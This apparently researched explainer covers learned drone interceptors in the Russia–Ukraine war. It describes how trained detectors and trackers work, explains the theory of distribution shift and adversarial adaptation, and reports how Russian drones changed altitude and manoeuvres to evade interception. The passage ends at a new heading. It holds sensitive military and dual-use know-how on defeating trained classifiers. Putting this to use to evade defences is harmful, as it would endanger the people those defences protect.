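# How attack drones can undermine learned interceptors by changing the way they fly

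## What is a learned drone interceptor, and which parts of it are trained on past threats?

An interceptor drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that destroys another aircraft in flight, usually by flying into it or exploding next to it. Interceptor drones became a distinct class of weapon in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Their main target there is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone with a triangular wing and an explosive charge. Russia now builds Shaheds itself and launches them at Ukrainian cities and power stations. Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026) reports that Russia launched about 2,800 Shaheds in 2023 and more than 41,500 in the first seven months of 2026.

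Ukraine never had enough anti-aircraft missiles for that many targets. In April 2024 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology hub, opened a competition for a cheaper drone that could reach targets at speeds of up to 150 km/h and heights of up to 1,500 metres, and that factories could mass-produce. Dozens of companies and volunteer groups responded. Defence24 estimates that a typical interceptor costs $1,000 to $2,000, while a Shahed costs Russia at least $40,000, according to the estimate in DroneXL (2026).

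Most drone interceptors have a pilot on the ground who watches a video feed and steers by hand. In a learned interceptor, a model trained on data handles at least one stage of the job: detecting the target, tracking it, or guiding the interceptor towards it. This definition covers both a drone whose only trained component draws a box around a distant target on the pilot's screen and a drone that flies nearly the whole way by itself. To judge how badly a change in the enemy's flying could disrupt a particular interceptor, one has to know which of its parts were trained on recordings of earlier attacks and which are based on physics and geometry.

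### What training means

Most software follows explicit rules written by programmers. Such rules work badly for recognising a Shahed, which may appear from any angle, in haze or at night, and so far away that it fills only a handful of pixels. Engineers therefore use machine learning: they gather many images, people mark the drone in each one, and an algorithm adjusts a model until the model's output agrees with the marks.

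The model is nearly always a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic containing thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in the brightness of each pixel and outputs the position of a box and a score for how closely the contents of the box match the category "Shahed". The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. For each example, the training algorithm measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough rounds, the engineers freeze the weights and copy them to the interceptor's computer.

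That computer can be modest. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian strike drone, which is related to interceptors but attacks targets on the ground, with a neural network running on an onboard microcomputer. The network uses hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company behind it, told NPR that this kind of AI is very different from what runs in data centres.

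Engineers check whether training worked by using test data, which are examples they kept out of the training. A network with enough weights can in effect store its training examples, so a good score on those is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. A good score on test data is better evidence, but only for inputs that resemble the test data, and a detector that does well on one set can do much worse on another. *Securing the Skies* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on counter-drone sensing, lists one camera-based detector's scores on three public collections of drone images. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the detector finds more of the drones and raises fewer false alarms. It scored 0.970 on the first collection, 0.678 on the second and 0.498 on the third, which was built around the problem of telling drones from birds.

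### One engagement, from first detection to strike

An engagement starts with a sensor on the ground. Radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to calculate an object's distance and speed. A camera records visible light or heat (infrared), which shows the object's shape and direction but does not directly measure its distance. An acoustic sensor uses a set of microphones to pick up engine and propeller noise, and estimates a rough direction from the differences in when the sound reaches each one.

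The sensors themselves are not trained on past threats. A radar receives an echo from a Shahed whether or not anyone has recorded one before. The trained part is the software that picks the drone out of the sensor's data. Dong and colleagues describe a radar system that feeds the flicker of spinning propellers in the echo to a neural network and locates small drones to within about 9 centimetres, ten times a second. An early network for recorded sound told drones from other noises 96% of the time, using a collection of only about 1,300 clips. A system that combined an infrared camera, an ordinary camera and microphones raised fewer false alarms than any of its sensors alone.

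Next, software classifies the object as a drone, a bird or a light aircraft, and if it is a drone, identifies the type. One network often does both detection and classification in a single pass, but classification is harder, and it gets harder as the categories get finer. The first network that researchers trained on a well-known public dataset of drones' radio signals could tell whether a drone was present with 99.7% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 84.5% with four categories and to 46.8% with ten, which included different flight modes of the same drones. Later methods raised the ten-category accuracy above 99% on the same recordings of the same three types of drone.

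Classification depends on past examples more than any other stage does. Its categories come from examples that people have labelled, so a network trained with only the categories "Shahed" and "bird" will assign a new kind of aircraft to one of them or reject it.

A detection gives the object's position at one moment, and an interceptor needs to know where the object is going. Estimating that is the tracker's job. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, and it works in a loop. From the target's last estimated position and speed, the filter predicts where the target should be now. Then a new measurement arrives, which will differ somewhat from the prediction because sensors are noisy and because targets do not fly perfectly evenly. The filter settles on a point between the two:

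new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

In this simplest case, K is a number between 0 and 1. The filter calculates it from how uncertain the prediction is and how noisy the sensor is. Suppose the prediction puts the target 5,000 metres away, the radar measures 5,040, and K is 0.25. The new estimate is 5,010 metres, and the filter uses it to make the next prediction.

No part of the classic Kalman filter is trained. To predict where a target will go, the filter needs a motion model, which is an assumption about how the target will move in the next moments. The simplest model assumes that the target holds its speed and heading. An engineer chooses the model and how much departure from it to allow for.

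Tracking can also mean following the target from one video frame to the next, and trained networks are common for this job. Some trackers run a detection network on every frame and link the results. Others use a Siamese network, which compares a small image of the target with patches of the new frame and returns the best match. An interceptor can carry both a trained tracker that follows the target in the video and an untrained one that estimates its path through space.

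A guidance rule then turns the track into steering. For decades the usual rule in missiles has been proportional navigation. Sailors know that if another ship stays on the same bearing while it gets closer, the two ships are going to collide, and proportional navigation steers the interceptor to bring about the same situation with its target. If the line of sight, the straight line from interceptor to target, is rotating, the interceptor is on course to miss. It therefore turns in the direction of the rotation, and it turns harder when the rotation is faster. When the line stops rotating, the interceptor flies straight on. In the textbook form, the sideways acceleration equals the rotation rate times the closing speed times a constant that the engineers fix in advance. This rule makes the interceptor head for where the target is going to be, whereas a drone that merely kept its nose on the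 target would tend to end up chasing it from behind.

Proportional navigation is a fixed guidance rule that needs no examples of past attacks, but it depends on a steady stream of good angle measurements. On a learned interceptor, those measurements come from a camera and a trained network. If the network loses the target or locks on to something else, the guidance can still fail.

Researchers have also begun to replace the guidance rule with a policy, a trained rule that turns what a drone observes into flight commands. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which software practises in simulation and receives higher numerical rewards for better attempts. Dong and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the field's emerging techniques. According to press accounts, Ukraine's interceptors use AI to recognise the target and home in on it. These accounts don't specify the steering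 rule, so they don't show whether any of the interceptors uses learned guidance.

Last, a person authorises the strike, at a stage that varies between designs. In the Blaze interceptor, as Janes describes it, radar detects the target, the drone takes off and makes its first approach automatically, and a human must visually confirm the attack once the drone is within striking range. The operator can also order the drone home or make it self-destruct. In other designs, a person decides much earlier.

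### P1-SUN and MaXon

Two Ukrainian systems from 2026 divide this work between pilot and software in different ways. SkyFall, a large drone manufacturer, makes the P1-SUN, a small rocket-shaped craft with four propellers. Pilots fly the ordinary version by hand. A newer version, the P1-SUN Long, carries a trained vision system. Varenikova watched it fly against a lightweight replica of a Shahed in a forest in central Ukraine, and reported on the flight in *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia*, the Spanish edition of a June 2026 New York Times report.

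The pilot flew the interceptor up by remote control. The AI system detected the replica long before the pilot could have, and marked it with a green square on the screen. The pilot flew closer until the silhouette was clear, ordered the system to follow it, and let go of the controls. When the interceptor had steered itself within striking distance, the pilot pressed a button for the final attack. In this system, the trained network takes part in detection and in the last stretch of the pursuit, while a person does the flying in between and makes the decisions to follow and to attack.

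SkyFall trained its system on more than 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions. It also flies exercises against replicas, but it could never launch enough replicas to train the system fully. According to SOFX's *SkyFall Unveils AI Interceptor That Hunts Shaheds Without GPUs* (2026), the company added synthetic data that imitates the appearance of enemy drones. The software runs on ordinary processors, without the graphics chips that most AI needs, and crews can load a new network in the field. The system locks on at up to half a mile, depending on the camera.

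Brave1 told Varenikova that dozens of companies, not just SkyFall, use the 10,000 videos to teach their systems to recognise Shaheds. Products that look like independent designs may therefore have learned from largely the same footage, and many of them could share any gaps in it. The footage probably includes few drones that escaped, since videos of interceptions mostly show drones that an interceptor managed to reach.

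MaXon Systems, a start-up founded in early 2025, has automated more of the sequence. Its chief executive, Oleksiy Solntsev, divides an interception into launch, transit to the target area, and terminal guidance, the final homing run. Defence Blog's *Ukraine's autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* reports that many Ukrainian developers have already automated the homing run. A sergeant with the call sign Pegasus, who leads an anti-drone platoon, says the harder problem is getting the interceptor to the right area and into a position from which homing can begin.

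MaXon's fixed-wing interceptor covers all three phases. The operator presses a button to launch it, and it climbs to a set altitude and waits. The operator then selects a target on a display fed by radar data, and software flies the interceptor there. Near the target, an onboard network recognises the Shahed and locks on, though the operator can cancel the attack at any moment, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*. In February 2026 the company reported a proven ground-based detection range of 16 kilometres, according to Tech.eu's *MaXon Systems secures funding to build autonomous air defence* (2026), but terminal guidance was still in testing.

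In Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says that this system automates 95% of the interception process, leaving the operator a single click to select the target. The percentage measures how much of the work the software does, not how often the interceptor hits. It also doesn't mean that 95% of the system is learned, since an ordinary autopilot can fly to a point supplied by radar. Going by these descriptions, the trained part of MaXon's interceptor is the recognition and lock at the end, much as in SkyFall's.

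The human check on that part differs between the two systems. SkyFall's pilot sees the target's outline on the screen before ordering the pursuit. MaXon's operator chooses a target from a radar display before the interceptor's camera is near it, and the network then identifies the target by camera. A human can still veto the attack, but the veto is less useful if nobody is looking closely at the picture, and such automation is partly meant to let one person oversee several interceptions at once. Company officials and commanders still told Varenikova that a human should confirm each kill.

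### How many interceptions involve a trained model

Very few did by the middle of 2026. In early June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used AI drones at scale. It added that machine learning is easier to put on a drone when the task is specific and predictable, which helps explain why developers began with recognising one well-known aircraft in the last moments of flight.

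In June 2026 SkyFall told Varenikova that its interceptors had made "dozens" of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November, among thousands of interceptions overall. SOFX reports the company's own total for the P1-SUN family as more than 3,500 Shaheds in six months. If "dozens" means fewer than 100, the AI-assisted strikes would be less than 3% of that total. The totals are imprecise. In April a defence ministry adviser had already credited the P1-SUN with more than 3,000 since the start of the year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026). MaXon's record was even shorter. DroneXL dates its first confirmed combat interceptions, in the Kharkiv region, to 8 June, but UNITED24 Media says Brave1 reported successful combat trials there on 22 May. The June date may be when the minister announced the interceptions.

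Piloted interceptors had become a main part of the defence. According to The Insider, interceptor drones, many flown by pilots hundreds of kilometres away, were shooting down as many as 45% of targets. They destroyed more than 3,500 enemy drones of various types in May 2026 alone, according to *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026), Censor.NET's summary of an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Texty.

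Trained software was spreading among interceptors by late summer 2026, mostly in forms that assist the operator. In August, military experts told the news agency РБК-Україна that some interceptors now carried systems that help the operator acquire and hold a target (*Штучний інтелект допомагає знищувати Шахеди, розповіли військові*). Crews receive the target's approximate area, height, speed and heading, fly the interceptor there, and then still have to search for the target by eye. The experts also claimed that automatic recognition reduces the chance of error to zero, but no detector in the research literature achieves this.

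The official and commercial counts from the autumn do not separate out the interceptions in which a trained model helped. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026), lists 2,722 Shaheds of the two propeller-driven models, 1,935 of the faster jet-powered model that Russia has lately favoured, and smaller numbers of missiles and other drones. Those totals combine interceptions by aircraft, missile batteries, jammers, gun crews and drone units. In UA.News' *Ukrainian Sting interceptors destroyed more than 15,000 Russian drones in one year* (2026), the maker of the Sting, a rival interceptor, claims about 1,600 drones for the same month and more than 15,500 for the year to September. It partly credits remote control by human pilots for that success. The public combat record of learned interceptors therefore still rests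 on SkyFall's few dozen strikes and MaXon's first successes near Kharkiv.

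## Why does a trained model depend on future threats resembling past ones?

A model learns from past attacks, and a defence then uses it against future ones. This works if the future attacks come from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning that the same kinds of drone turn up about as often and look and fly the same way. Most machine learning relies on this assumption. A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on is called distribution shift, and fairly simple mathematics shows how it can affect the model's error.

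### Expected error

Let x stand for an input, such as a video frame or a few seconds of radar track, and y for the correct answer, such as "drone" or "bird". A distribution D gives every pair of x and y a probability. In air defence, D includes the threat distribution, which is the mix of drone types, appearances and flight behaviours that a defence meets, with how often each occurs. It also includes the birds and light aircraft in the same sky. A loss function scores each answer that the model h gives, here with 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a mistake. The expected error is the average loss, weighted by probability:

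error of h under D = E[loss(y, h(x))], where (x, y) follows D

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2011) notes that the expected error under this loss is the probability of a mistake.

Nobody can calculate the model's expected error exactly, because nobody knows all the probabilities. Engineers only have a sample, which is their recordings. Training lowers the average loss on this sample, and with enough examples that average comes close to the expected error under the distribution that produced them. There is no such assurance for any other distribution. Inputs missing from the recordings had no influence on the weights, and rare ones had very little.

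Suppose a detector finds 95% of familiar drones and 40% of a new kind. While the new kind makes up 2% of attacks, the overall detection rate is

0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 40% = 93.9%

When the new kind grows to 60% of attacks, the rate becomes

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 40% = 62%

The model has not changed, but it now misses 38 of every 100 attacking drones, up from about 6. If the engineers test it again on their old recordings, it will still score 93.9%.

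Training leaves such a weakness in place because fixing it barely improves the overall detection rate. In the same example, at a 2% share, the new kind accounts for only 1.2 of the 6.1 percentage points of missed drones. Halving the misses on the new kind would raise the overall rate by 0.6 points, less than the gain from finding one more familiar drone in every hundred. A second detector might find 90% of the familiar drones and 80% of the new kind. On the old mix it would find 89.8% of all drones, against 93.9% for the first, so a developer who compares the two on old recordings will choose the first. The second is better once the new kind exceeds about 11% of attacks, and at 60% it finds 84% of all drones.

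These detectors are hypothetical, but the mix of drones can change this much in practice. The Ukrainian defence ministry reported that the jet-powered model made up about two-fifths of the Shaheds shot down in September 2026.

### A ceiling on the error with new data

The example assumed that somebody already knew how well the detector does on the new kind of drone. In practice defenders find that out late. A theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, puts a ceiling on the new error without assuming that knowledge. It applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as "drone" and "not a drone". Leaving out a correction for the limited size of the samples, it reads:

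new error ≤ old error + ½d + λ

The old error is the expected error under the training distribution. For a drone defence, the share of mistakes on test footage of earlier attacks estimates this error. Ordinary training reduces this term but not the other two.

The distance d between the old data and the new is defined for a family of models, such as every possible setting of one network's weights. Any two models in the family disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones, and d is twice the largest difference between those two shares across all pairs of models. The definition ignores changes that make no difference to any model in the family. If the new drones differ only in a serial number that no camera can resolve, d is zero.

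Ben-David and colleagues also show how to estimate a closely related distance by training a classifier to tell old recordings from new ones. The distance is near zero if the classifier does no better than guessing, and reaches its maximum of 2 if it separates them perfectly. At that maximum, the ceiling on the error rises to 100% or more, so it no longer limits the error. Nobody has to identify the objects in the new recordings, so a similar comparison can also serve as a warning that the threat has changed.

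The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new errors that any single model in the family could reach. If λ is small, one model could handle both the old and the new drones, though engineers would still have to find it. But λ would be large if a new attack drone looked the same on camera as a light aircraft that had always been harmless. No model in the family could then handle both old and new drones, and retraining on the same camera's pictures would not fix that, so the defence would need another sensor.

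The bound can be proved by comparing h with the best joint model, which is the one that achieves λ. Whenever h makes a mistake on new data, either the best joint model makes it too or the two models disagree. The new error of h is therefore at most the best joint model's new error plus the rate at which the two disagree on new data. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on old data. On old data they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the old rate is at most the sum of their old errors. The new error of h is then at most its old error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the best joint model's old and new errors. With an old error of 5%, a ½d of 10% and a λ of 4%, the new error can't exceed 19%.

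The model's actual error may well be much lower, since the theorem gives only an upper limit. The theorem is also hard to apply in practice, because measuring λ requires new, correctly labeled examples, and defenders have few of those in the first days of a new threat.

Later researchers replaced λ with a direct measure of how far the correct answers differ between old and new data. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this measure has no definite value when some new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones, because the old data contain nothing there to compare with. They instead pair new inputs with nearby old ones and compare the answers within each pair, which gives a ceiling that engineers can estimate from samples. The estimate still requires labelled examples of the new data, so the method is better suited to explaining failures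 than predicting them.

### Three ways the data can shift

The probability of a pair (x, y) can be split into how often the input x occurs and how likely each class y is given that input. It can also be split into how common each class is and what members of that class look like. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use these splits to organize earlier work, in which different authors had given the same shift different names.

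In a **covariate shift**, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. A drone in front of trees is still a drone, but a network trained mostly on sky may miss it. *DrIFT* (Dadboud, Azad and colleagues, 2024) measured this with a standard detection network trained on simulated images of drones seen from the ground against a winter sky. The network's average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding drones without raising false alarms, was 67.1 for drones against the sky and 0.2 for drones against trees. A second network, trained on real footage, had the same problem, scoring 73.7 against the sky and 0.5 against trees.

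In the same experiment, the first network's score against a winter sky fell to 35.6 when the simulated camera was in the air instead of on the ground. Its score on real drones filmed from the ground against the sky was only 9.5. SkyFall adds synthetic pictures to its 10,000 real videos, so its system has a much better basis than a network that saw only simulations. But the score of 9.5 on real drones is a reason not to count synthetic pictures as equal to real ones.

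A **prior probability shift**, or label shift, changes how common each class is but not what its members look like. Suppose a detector flags 95% of drones and 1% of birds. On a night with 100 drones and 1,000 birds, it raises about 95 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are real. On a quiet night with 10 drones and 1,000 birds, only about half are real. A crew that learned to trust the alarms during heavy attacks would then send about half its interceptors after birds. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs, also treats the extreme case, the arrival of a class with no training examples, as a label shift.

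**Concept shift** means that the same input now calls for a different answer. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq et al., 2025) describes it in software that controls traffic lights. The software counts the cars in each lane, and once traffic patterns change, the same count can lead to a very different situation a few minutes later. The same problem can arise in predicting a drone's motion. If attack drones that had flown straight for ten seconds nearly always kept going straight, a model trained on their tracks will predict more of the same. If the drones later begin to turn at that point, the first ten seconds of track will look the same, but the prediction will be wrong. Decoys can also cause concept shift in a classifier, because a silhouette that always belonged to an armed drone may belong to an armed drone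 or an unarmed copy once the opponent starts sending decoys.

The type of shift can depend on what the model predicts. When the new kind of drone grew from 2% to 60% of attacks in the example above, the change was a covariate shift for a network that only separates drones from everything else, but a prior probability shift for one that names the type of drone. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If only the proportions have changed, engineers can often correct for this by adjusting the alarm threshold. After a covariate shift, they need examples from the new range of inputs. After a concept shift, some of the old examples have labels that are no longer correct, and keeping them in the training data can make the model less accurate.

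Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider concept shift the hardest of the three kinds of shift. In 2011, they wrote that they regarded the problem as impossible to solve when the inputs and their meaning change at once. They also observed that an adversary can cause any kind of shift, including this combined one.

### When a shift does little harm

A model can perform almost as well after a large change in its inputs if the features it relies on stay the same. In Dadboud and colleagues' tests, the network that had failed badly in front of trees scored 67.1 on drones seen from the ground in clear weather, the only weather it had trained on. It scored 63.0 in simulated snow, 75.8 in rain and 98.7 in fog, so rain and fog did not hurt it in this test. Real weather may be harder than the simulator's, but anyone judging by eye would probably have expected the fog to do more damage than the trees.

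Chen and Xia found the same in a more controlled setting. They generated artificial data from a known rule and trained a model of the same mathematical form, so it could learn the rule almost exactly. Moving the inputs away from the training data had only a minor effect on the model's error, but changing the rule had a larger one. They reached a similar conclusion about a public competition to predict the heat stability of enzymes, in which thousands of entrants struggled to make predictions that held for new enzyme families. Chen and Xia attribute the failure mainly to differences in how the measured features related to stability.

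How much accuracy a network loses on unfamiliar data also depends on the network. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on another that showed the same kinds of scene. The smallest network lost 13.8 percentage points of accuracy and the most robust lost 7.4. All three had scored about 98% or better on the original collection, so those scores did little to predict the difference.

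Not every new paint scheme or flight path will defeat a trained interceptor. A network that recognises the outline of a triangular wing may still work well against a Shahed that flies higher or faster than before. But engineers seldom know which features their network relies on. The network tested on drones in front of trees had apparently learned something about drones that held only against a plain background, and its score on sky pictures did not reveal this.

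### Why an opponent is worse than the weather

Adversarial adaptation is a distribution shift that an opponent causes in order to defeat the defence. Ordinary shifts, such as thickening fog, happen regardless of what a model handles badly, so most of them miss its weak points. That is the main reason for optimism about ordinary shifts, and it doesn't apply here, because an opponent who notices that a detector has trouble with fog can send every drone through it.

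Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, were among the first to treat classification against an adversary as a game. They pointed out that methods for data that drift over time were not enough, because those methods do not allow the drift to depend on the classifier. In their game, a classifier tries to label messages correctly, and an adversary alters the bad ones to get them through. Each alteration carries a penalty for the adversary. The adversary chooses the successful set of changes with the lowest total penalty, but makes no changes if that penalty outweighs the benefit of getting through.

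They tested this on email, using a filter that adds up the evidence from each word in a message. Their main collection held 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, and the filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated spammer added up to 20 words to each spam message, choosing the words that the filter most associated with legitimate mail, the filter missed all 481.

Changing the source of the mail, a form of ordinary drift, hurt the filter less than 20 well-chosen words did. When Dalvi and colleagues trained the filter on this collection and used it on mail from an entirely different one, it did only marginally worse than a filter trained on the second collection.

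They also built a filter that anticipates the spammer. For each message, it identifies the ordinary spam messages that the spammer could have turned into this one at an acceptable cost, and includes their probability when judging whether the message is spam. It missed 93 of the 481 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, it missed 164, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter. However, the improved filter had been given the spammer's exact options and costs. The designers of an air defence would have to guess what their opponent can do, and would lose some of this advantage if they guessed wrong.

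The spammer's trick resembles a better-known attack on neural networks, in which someone alters the pixels of a picture so slightly that a person notices nothing odd but the network misreads it. That attack exploits quirks of a particular network's weights. A drone that flies in a new way instead changes the event being filmed, and the camera records it accurately. Training a network to withstand altered pixels therefore gives little protection against a new flight path. A new flight path can also mislead a pilot who is used to the old pattern, or a system that contains no trained network, such as a Kalman filter whose motion model assumes steady flight.

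### What it costs the opponent to change

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) made the role of cost more precise. In its introductory example, on school admissions, the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school. But if a school began to select pupils by that number, parents could buy books that nobody reads, and the number would then predict very little.

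In their model, one player publishes a classifier and the other responds. The second player gets −1 if it is rejected and +1 if it is accepted, so it gains 2 by moving from rejection to acceptance. It therefore changes its features from x to x′ only if x′ gets it accepted and the penalty for the change is less than 2.

For an attack drone, "acceptance" means that the defence fails to recognise or catch it. Changing the drone to achieve this gives it a better chance of reaching the target, but may take money or months of engineering, or reduce its range, accuracy or explosive charge. Defenders would do best to rely on features that are hard for the attacker to change. Colour is easy to change, but carrying a heavy charge several hundred kilometres to a fixed target is part of the drone's purpose, and physics limits what an aircraft with that load can do. The stable features that protect a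 model from ordinary shifts will protect it from an opponent only if they are also hard to fake.

Hardt and colleagues proved that for certain simple forms of cost, a learning algorithm can get close to the best result any classifier could achieve against such an opponent. They also proved that, for costs in general, even approximating the best result is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. In an experiment on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when they had misjudged the costs and the spammers made only small changes. Unlike an air defence and an attack drone, the two sides in their model can share an interest, since a school and a good applicant both want the applicant admitted.

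This model and the version of the game by Dalvi and colleagues both assume that the opponent knows the classifier. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that perfect knowledge is unrealistic, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a spam filter to get past it. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), the opponent also has to estimate the classifier from examples of its decisions. Russia presumably doesn't have the weights of Ukrainian networks, but it can often find out which of its drones got through. If it repeats what worked last week and drops what failed, its attacks will move towards the defence's weak points, even if it doesn't understand why they work. Secrecy slows this down, but Hardt and colleagues call it "not a robust solution", since information leaks and outsiders can often learn from a classifier's decisions.

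### Retraining against a moving target

The obvious response is to collect new footage and train again. But the new model will alter the attacks too. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. In their notation a model has parameters θ, which are its weights, and D(θ) is the distribution that results once that model is in use. The quantity to minimise is then

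E[loss(z; θ)], where z follows D(θ)

Here z is an input and its correct answer. The weights θ now appear twice because changing them changes both the model's answers and the cases it must handle. Ordinary training accounts only for the change in answers. It finds the best weights for the data that resulted from deploying the previous model, but deploying the new weights changes the data again.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. If the direction of that dependence is reversed, the example fits an opponent who avoids doing what the model predicts. Suppose drones turn left 80% of the time before any model is in use, and defenders train a model that predicts "left" with a probability of 80%. For every percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50%, the attackers cut their share of left turns by half a point from the original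 80%, which brings it down to 65%. When the defenders retrain, the prediction drops to 65% and the share of left turns rises to 72.5%. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the share both settle near 70%.

If the attackers react more strongly, by 1.2 points for every point, the share of left turns goes from 80% to 44%, then to 87%, 35% and 98%. Each new model is correct about the attacks that came before it, but further off about the next ones than the previous model was. Retraining makes the errors larger, even though each round of training works as it should.

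Under the general theorem, retraining likewise settles down if the data change little enough in response to changes in the model and if the loss function is suitably regular and bowl-shaped. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. The neural networks in interceptors do not have bowl-shaped loss functions, so the theorem does not guarantee that retraining them will settle. Dalvi and colleagues saw endless cycling when they ran their game for many rounds. The filter began to treat words that spammers had used to look honest as suspicious, the spammers dropped those words, and the filter went back to treating them as signs of honest email. Its performance kept alternating between two levels.

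A stable result is not necessarily a good one. In the example that settled at 70%, the drones ended up less predictable than they were at the start. A model that always predicted 65% would lower the average squared error from 0.210 to 0.205. The attackers would then turn left 72.5% of the time, and their more regular behavior would reduce the error by more than the inaccurate prediction would increase it. The difference is tiny here, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that the stable points of retraining can be far from the best available.

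New interceptor footage also has a gap, because it includes too few drones that escaped. A bank has a similar gap when it tries to improve its credit model, because it knows whether its borrowers repaid but has no repayment record for the applicants it turned down. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe the bank's problem as sample selection bias, in which the way people collect data leaves some cases out. Retraining an interceptor can preserve the gap, because the current model affects which drones appear in the footage used to train the next one.

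These theories all assume a more predictable opponent than a real one. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that performative prediction assumes the opponent's reaction changes smoothly with the model, whereas strategic classification derives the reaction from the opponent's goals. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times. That assumption fails if the opponent builds a new aircraft between the two deployments, such as Russia's jet-powered version of the Shahed.

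## How have attack drones changed their behaviour, and what happened to interception?

Russia has changed the way its drones fly several times since 2024, usually after Ukraine found a good way to shoot them down. Much of the public record comes from one radio specialist, Serhii Beskrestnov, known as Flash. He posts photographs and observations on Telegram, and has advised the defence ministry and then the president. Ukrainian units, officials and journalists supply most of the rest.

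### Reconnaissance drones that swerved

In autumn 2024 a National Guard crew chased a ZALA 421, a small Russian reconnaissance drone, with a piloted interceptor. As the interceptor closed in, the ZALA dropped to one side and changed course and height. Militarnyi's *Russian UAVs begin to maneuver away from threats* reports that the drone repeated these moves as the interceptor approached, which suggested a pre-programmed response. The trigger was unclear. The drone had no visible camera, and Militarnyi thought it might have detected the interceptor's radio signals.

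A drone that always swerves the same way may surprise the first crew that meets it, but after a few encounters a pilot can expect the swerve, and a model can learn it once the training footage contains enough examples. This was one unit's account of one type of drone, though. By March 2025, some Russian reconnaissance drones carried a camera and image-recognition software that picked one of several evasive manoeuvres, according to Militarnyi's *Russians Have Begun to Serially Equip Supercam Drones With Interceptor Evasion Systems* (2025). Having several possible manoeuvres makes the drone's next move harder to anticipate.

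By September 2025 most Supercams, another reconnaissance type, came from the factory with a detector that makes the drone turn when a strong radio signal is close. According to Beskrestnov, the device can detect interceptors because they cannot fly without sending video. It would therefore work the same way whether or not the interceptor carried a trained model. The detectors did not stop the losses, and by early that month a single Ukrainian charity project had counted almost 4,000 reconnaissance and attack drones shot down. Nobody published a matching count of escapes, so how much the evasion helped is unknown.

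### Shaheds at new heights

The first Shaheds flew simple routes at heights between about 300 metres and 2 kilometres. In *Ukraine’s Race to Outfly and Outsmart the Shahed Drone*, Oleksandr Korzh, a Ukrainian instructor of interceptor pilots, tells Jacobsen that Ukraine sent out mobile teams with machine guns and thermal cameras, and that Russia flew the drones higher once these teams became effective. By May 2025 the drones usually flew at 1.5 to 2 kilometres, according to an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Texty, summarised in Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses*. Even radar-guided guns had become less effective. Russia was also sending wooden decoys that looked like large aircraft on radar.

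Shaheds began flying higher in response to guns, which created an opportunity for interceptor drones. The 7th Air Assault Corps' *50% More Shahed Drones Shot Down in the Corps’ Area of Responsibility* (2025) reports that Shaheds in its sector had moved from below 1 kilometre to an altitude of 2 or 3 kilometres. The corps shot down 16 of them in September 2025, 9 with newly arrived interceptor drones. People flew these interceptors wearing video goggles, and automatic target acquisition was still only planned.

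Russia later also sent some drones very low. Korzh considers these the hardest to catch, because an interceptor chasing close to the ground soon loses its control and video signals. In December 2026 Beskrestnov described drones crossing much of the country at high altitude and then descending near Kyiv, according to Fakti.bg's *New Russian technology poses a serious challenge for Ukraine*. Each height causes problems for a different part of the defence, so there is no reason to expect the drones to settle on one.

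The share of long-range drones that Ukraine intercepted fell from 98% in February 2025 to as low as 80% in October, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine’s “counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%* (2026). Flight behaviour was only part of the reason. Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026) reports that monthly launches of drones and missiles rose from about 2,600 in January to 6,297 in July. It also lists better Russian guidance, decoys, Ukraine's shortage of radars and its undertrained crews.

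### Shaheds that dodge

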